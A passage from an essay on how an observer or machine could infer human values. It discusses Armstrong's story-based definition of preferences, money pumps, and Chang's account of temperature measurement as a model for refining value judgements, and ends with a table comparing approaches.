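These stories explain why Armstrong calls it a bias when a random number lowers a buyer's offer, but not when a public insult does. In the random-number version, the room is calm, nobody's pride is involved, and the number is unrelated to anything the buyer cares about. No preference in his story about himself could explain the lower offer, so people treat it as an error. Shame and pride do appear in such stories, which usually contain a few rich emotions rather than thousands of tiny preferences. People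 call an isolated preference a quirk or a compulsion when it fits none of these stories.

The reader who imagined someone paying for the pleasure of anchoring used the example to question "money pumps", which economists often use to prove that someone is irrational. Someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A will pay a little for each swap, and can keep swapping until she has no money left. But if she enjoyed the swapping, she would only be paying for entertainment, as people do at a fairground. To rule that out, an observer needs an account of what people can sensibly enjoy.

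Armstrong's proposal would supply this account by first teaching a machine to recognise emotions and personal stories. The machine would need to do this only about as well as people do, and could then ask questions and work out for itself which answers to trust. He expects this to be more stable than letting the machine invent its own categories, and hopes the machine could find wants that people aren't aware of but would endorse.

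The main problem is that different people would write different definitions. Armstrong himself says that human values and stories are inconsistent and incomplete, and that people from different cultures would resolve the inconsistencies differently. In one family's stories the smoker is a free spirit, and in another's she is a victim of tobacco companies. Both families can apply their definitions without error. The best reply is that people still agree about most everyday cases, much as Lewis's charitable interpreter relies on values he shares with Karl. Where people disagree, a machine could ask for guidance.

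### Could values be measured like temperature?

A definition can change. In *Inventing Temperature* (2004), the philosopher Hasok Chang describes how scientists escaped a circle much like the one facing an observer of the smoker. To check whether mercury expands evenly as it gets hotter, a scientist needs to know the true temperature, and for that she needs a thermometer she already trusts.

Scientists learning to measure temperature began with the feeling of hot and cold. They built instruments that mostly agreed with those feelings, then came to trust the instruments enough to correct the feelings, as when lukewarm water seems warm to a cold hand and cool to a hot one. For a numerical scale, they needed fixed points, such as the temperature of boiling water. They later found that this temperature varied with the air pressure and even with the vessel, so they adjusted for pressure and measured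 the steam instead of the water.

In the 1840s, the French physicist Henri Victor Regnault compared thermometers without assuming he knew the true temperature. He checked whether thermometers of the same type agreed with one another even when they were built differently. Mercury thermometers made from different kinds of glass disagreed at high temperatures, while air thermometers agreed much more closely. Later physicists built a theory of temperature that didn't depend on any particular substance. Chang calls this process epistemic iteration. Scientists start from a standard they can't fully justify, use it to learn something, and use what they learned to improve the standard.

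An observer of the smoker might hope to do the same. He could start by assuming some shared judgements, such as that people dislike being burned, and use them to test smiles, ratings and response times. He could then drop the measures that did badly and perhaps revise some of the original judgements.

Scientists could correct their thermometers because temperature has regularities that don't depend on anyone's opinion. Two objects left in contact end up at the same temperature, and pure ice always melts at the same temperature at a given pressure. Values have a few similar regularities. People usually choose faster between options that differ more in value. New cardholders who pay a late fee learn to avoid it. The woman who refused the cake takes a slice once she hears that it contains no nuts. With enough such facts, an observer can learn to recognise noise, inexperience and false belief,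 and find out which signals are unreliable around which people.

The helper can't tell from these regularities which end of the smoker's scale of values is better. The direction of a temperature scale is only a convention. Anders Celsius originally put boiling water at 0 degrees and freezing water at 100, and when his successors reversed the scale, nobody's predictions changed. But if the helper reversed the scale of the smoker's values, he would buy her cigarettes instead of patches. He has to get the direction from the fixed points, which are judgements, and he can revise any one of them only by relying on others.

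Finding that one concept covers two things also has different consequences in physics and in the study of values. In the eighteenth century, Joseph Black showed that melting ice absorbs heat without getting warmer, so heat and temperature had to be two things. Physicists could keep both quantities and measure each. Berridge's experiments similarly separated "wanting" from "liking". The smoker's doctor can measure her craving, her pleasure and her plan to stop, but to help her, he still has to decide which of them to serve.

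Values also vary more than melting points do. They differ between people, change over a lifetime, and can change when someone asks about them. Interpretation can still improve. Psychologists have already learned to distrust smiles in company and ratings made long after the event. But they have made the most progress on questions of accuracy, and the smoker's case also involves a question of authority.

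### The assumptions side by side

| Proposal | What it takes as given | The signal it trusts most | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrate on solved cases | what people want in some tasks, and that they plan similarly in others | behaviour in those tasks | new cases with different biases, such as cravings |
| Use choices alone | that preferring means choosing | choices | any question about whether a choice was a mistake |
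| Use felt experience | that how life feels is what matters | ratings made at the time | people who want more than good experiences |
| Weigh several indicators | that the indicators don't all share an error | agreement among choices, reports and experts | cases where they conflict, or agree for a bad reason |
| Make the judgement part of the definition | the emotions and stories by which people tell wants from lapses | shared human judgement | people and cultures whose stories differ |
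| Improve concept and instrument together | a few fixed points and some stable regularities | whichever instruments prove most consistent | the direction of the scale, and the choice between craving, pleasure and plan |
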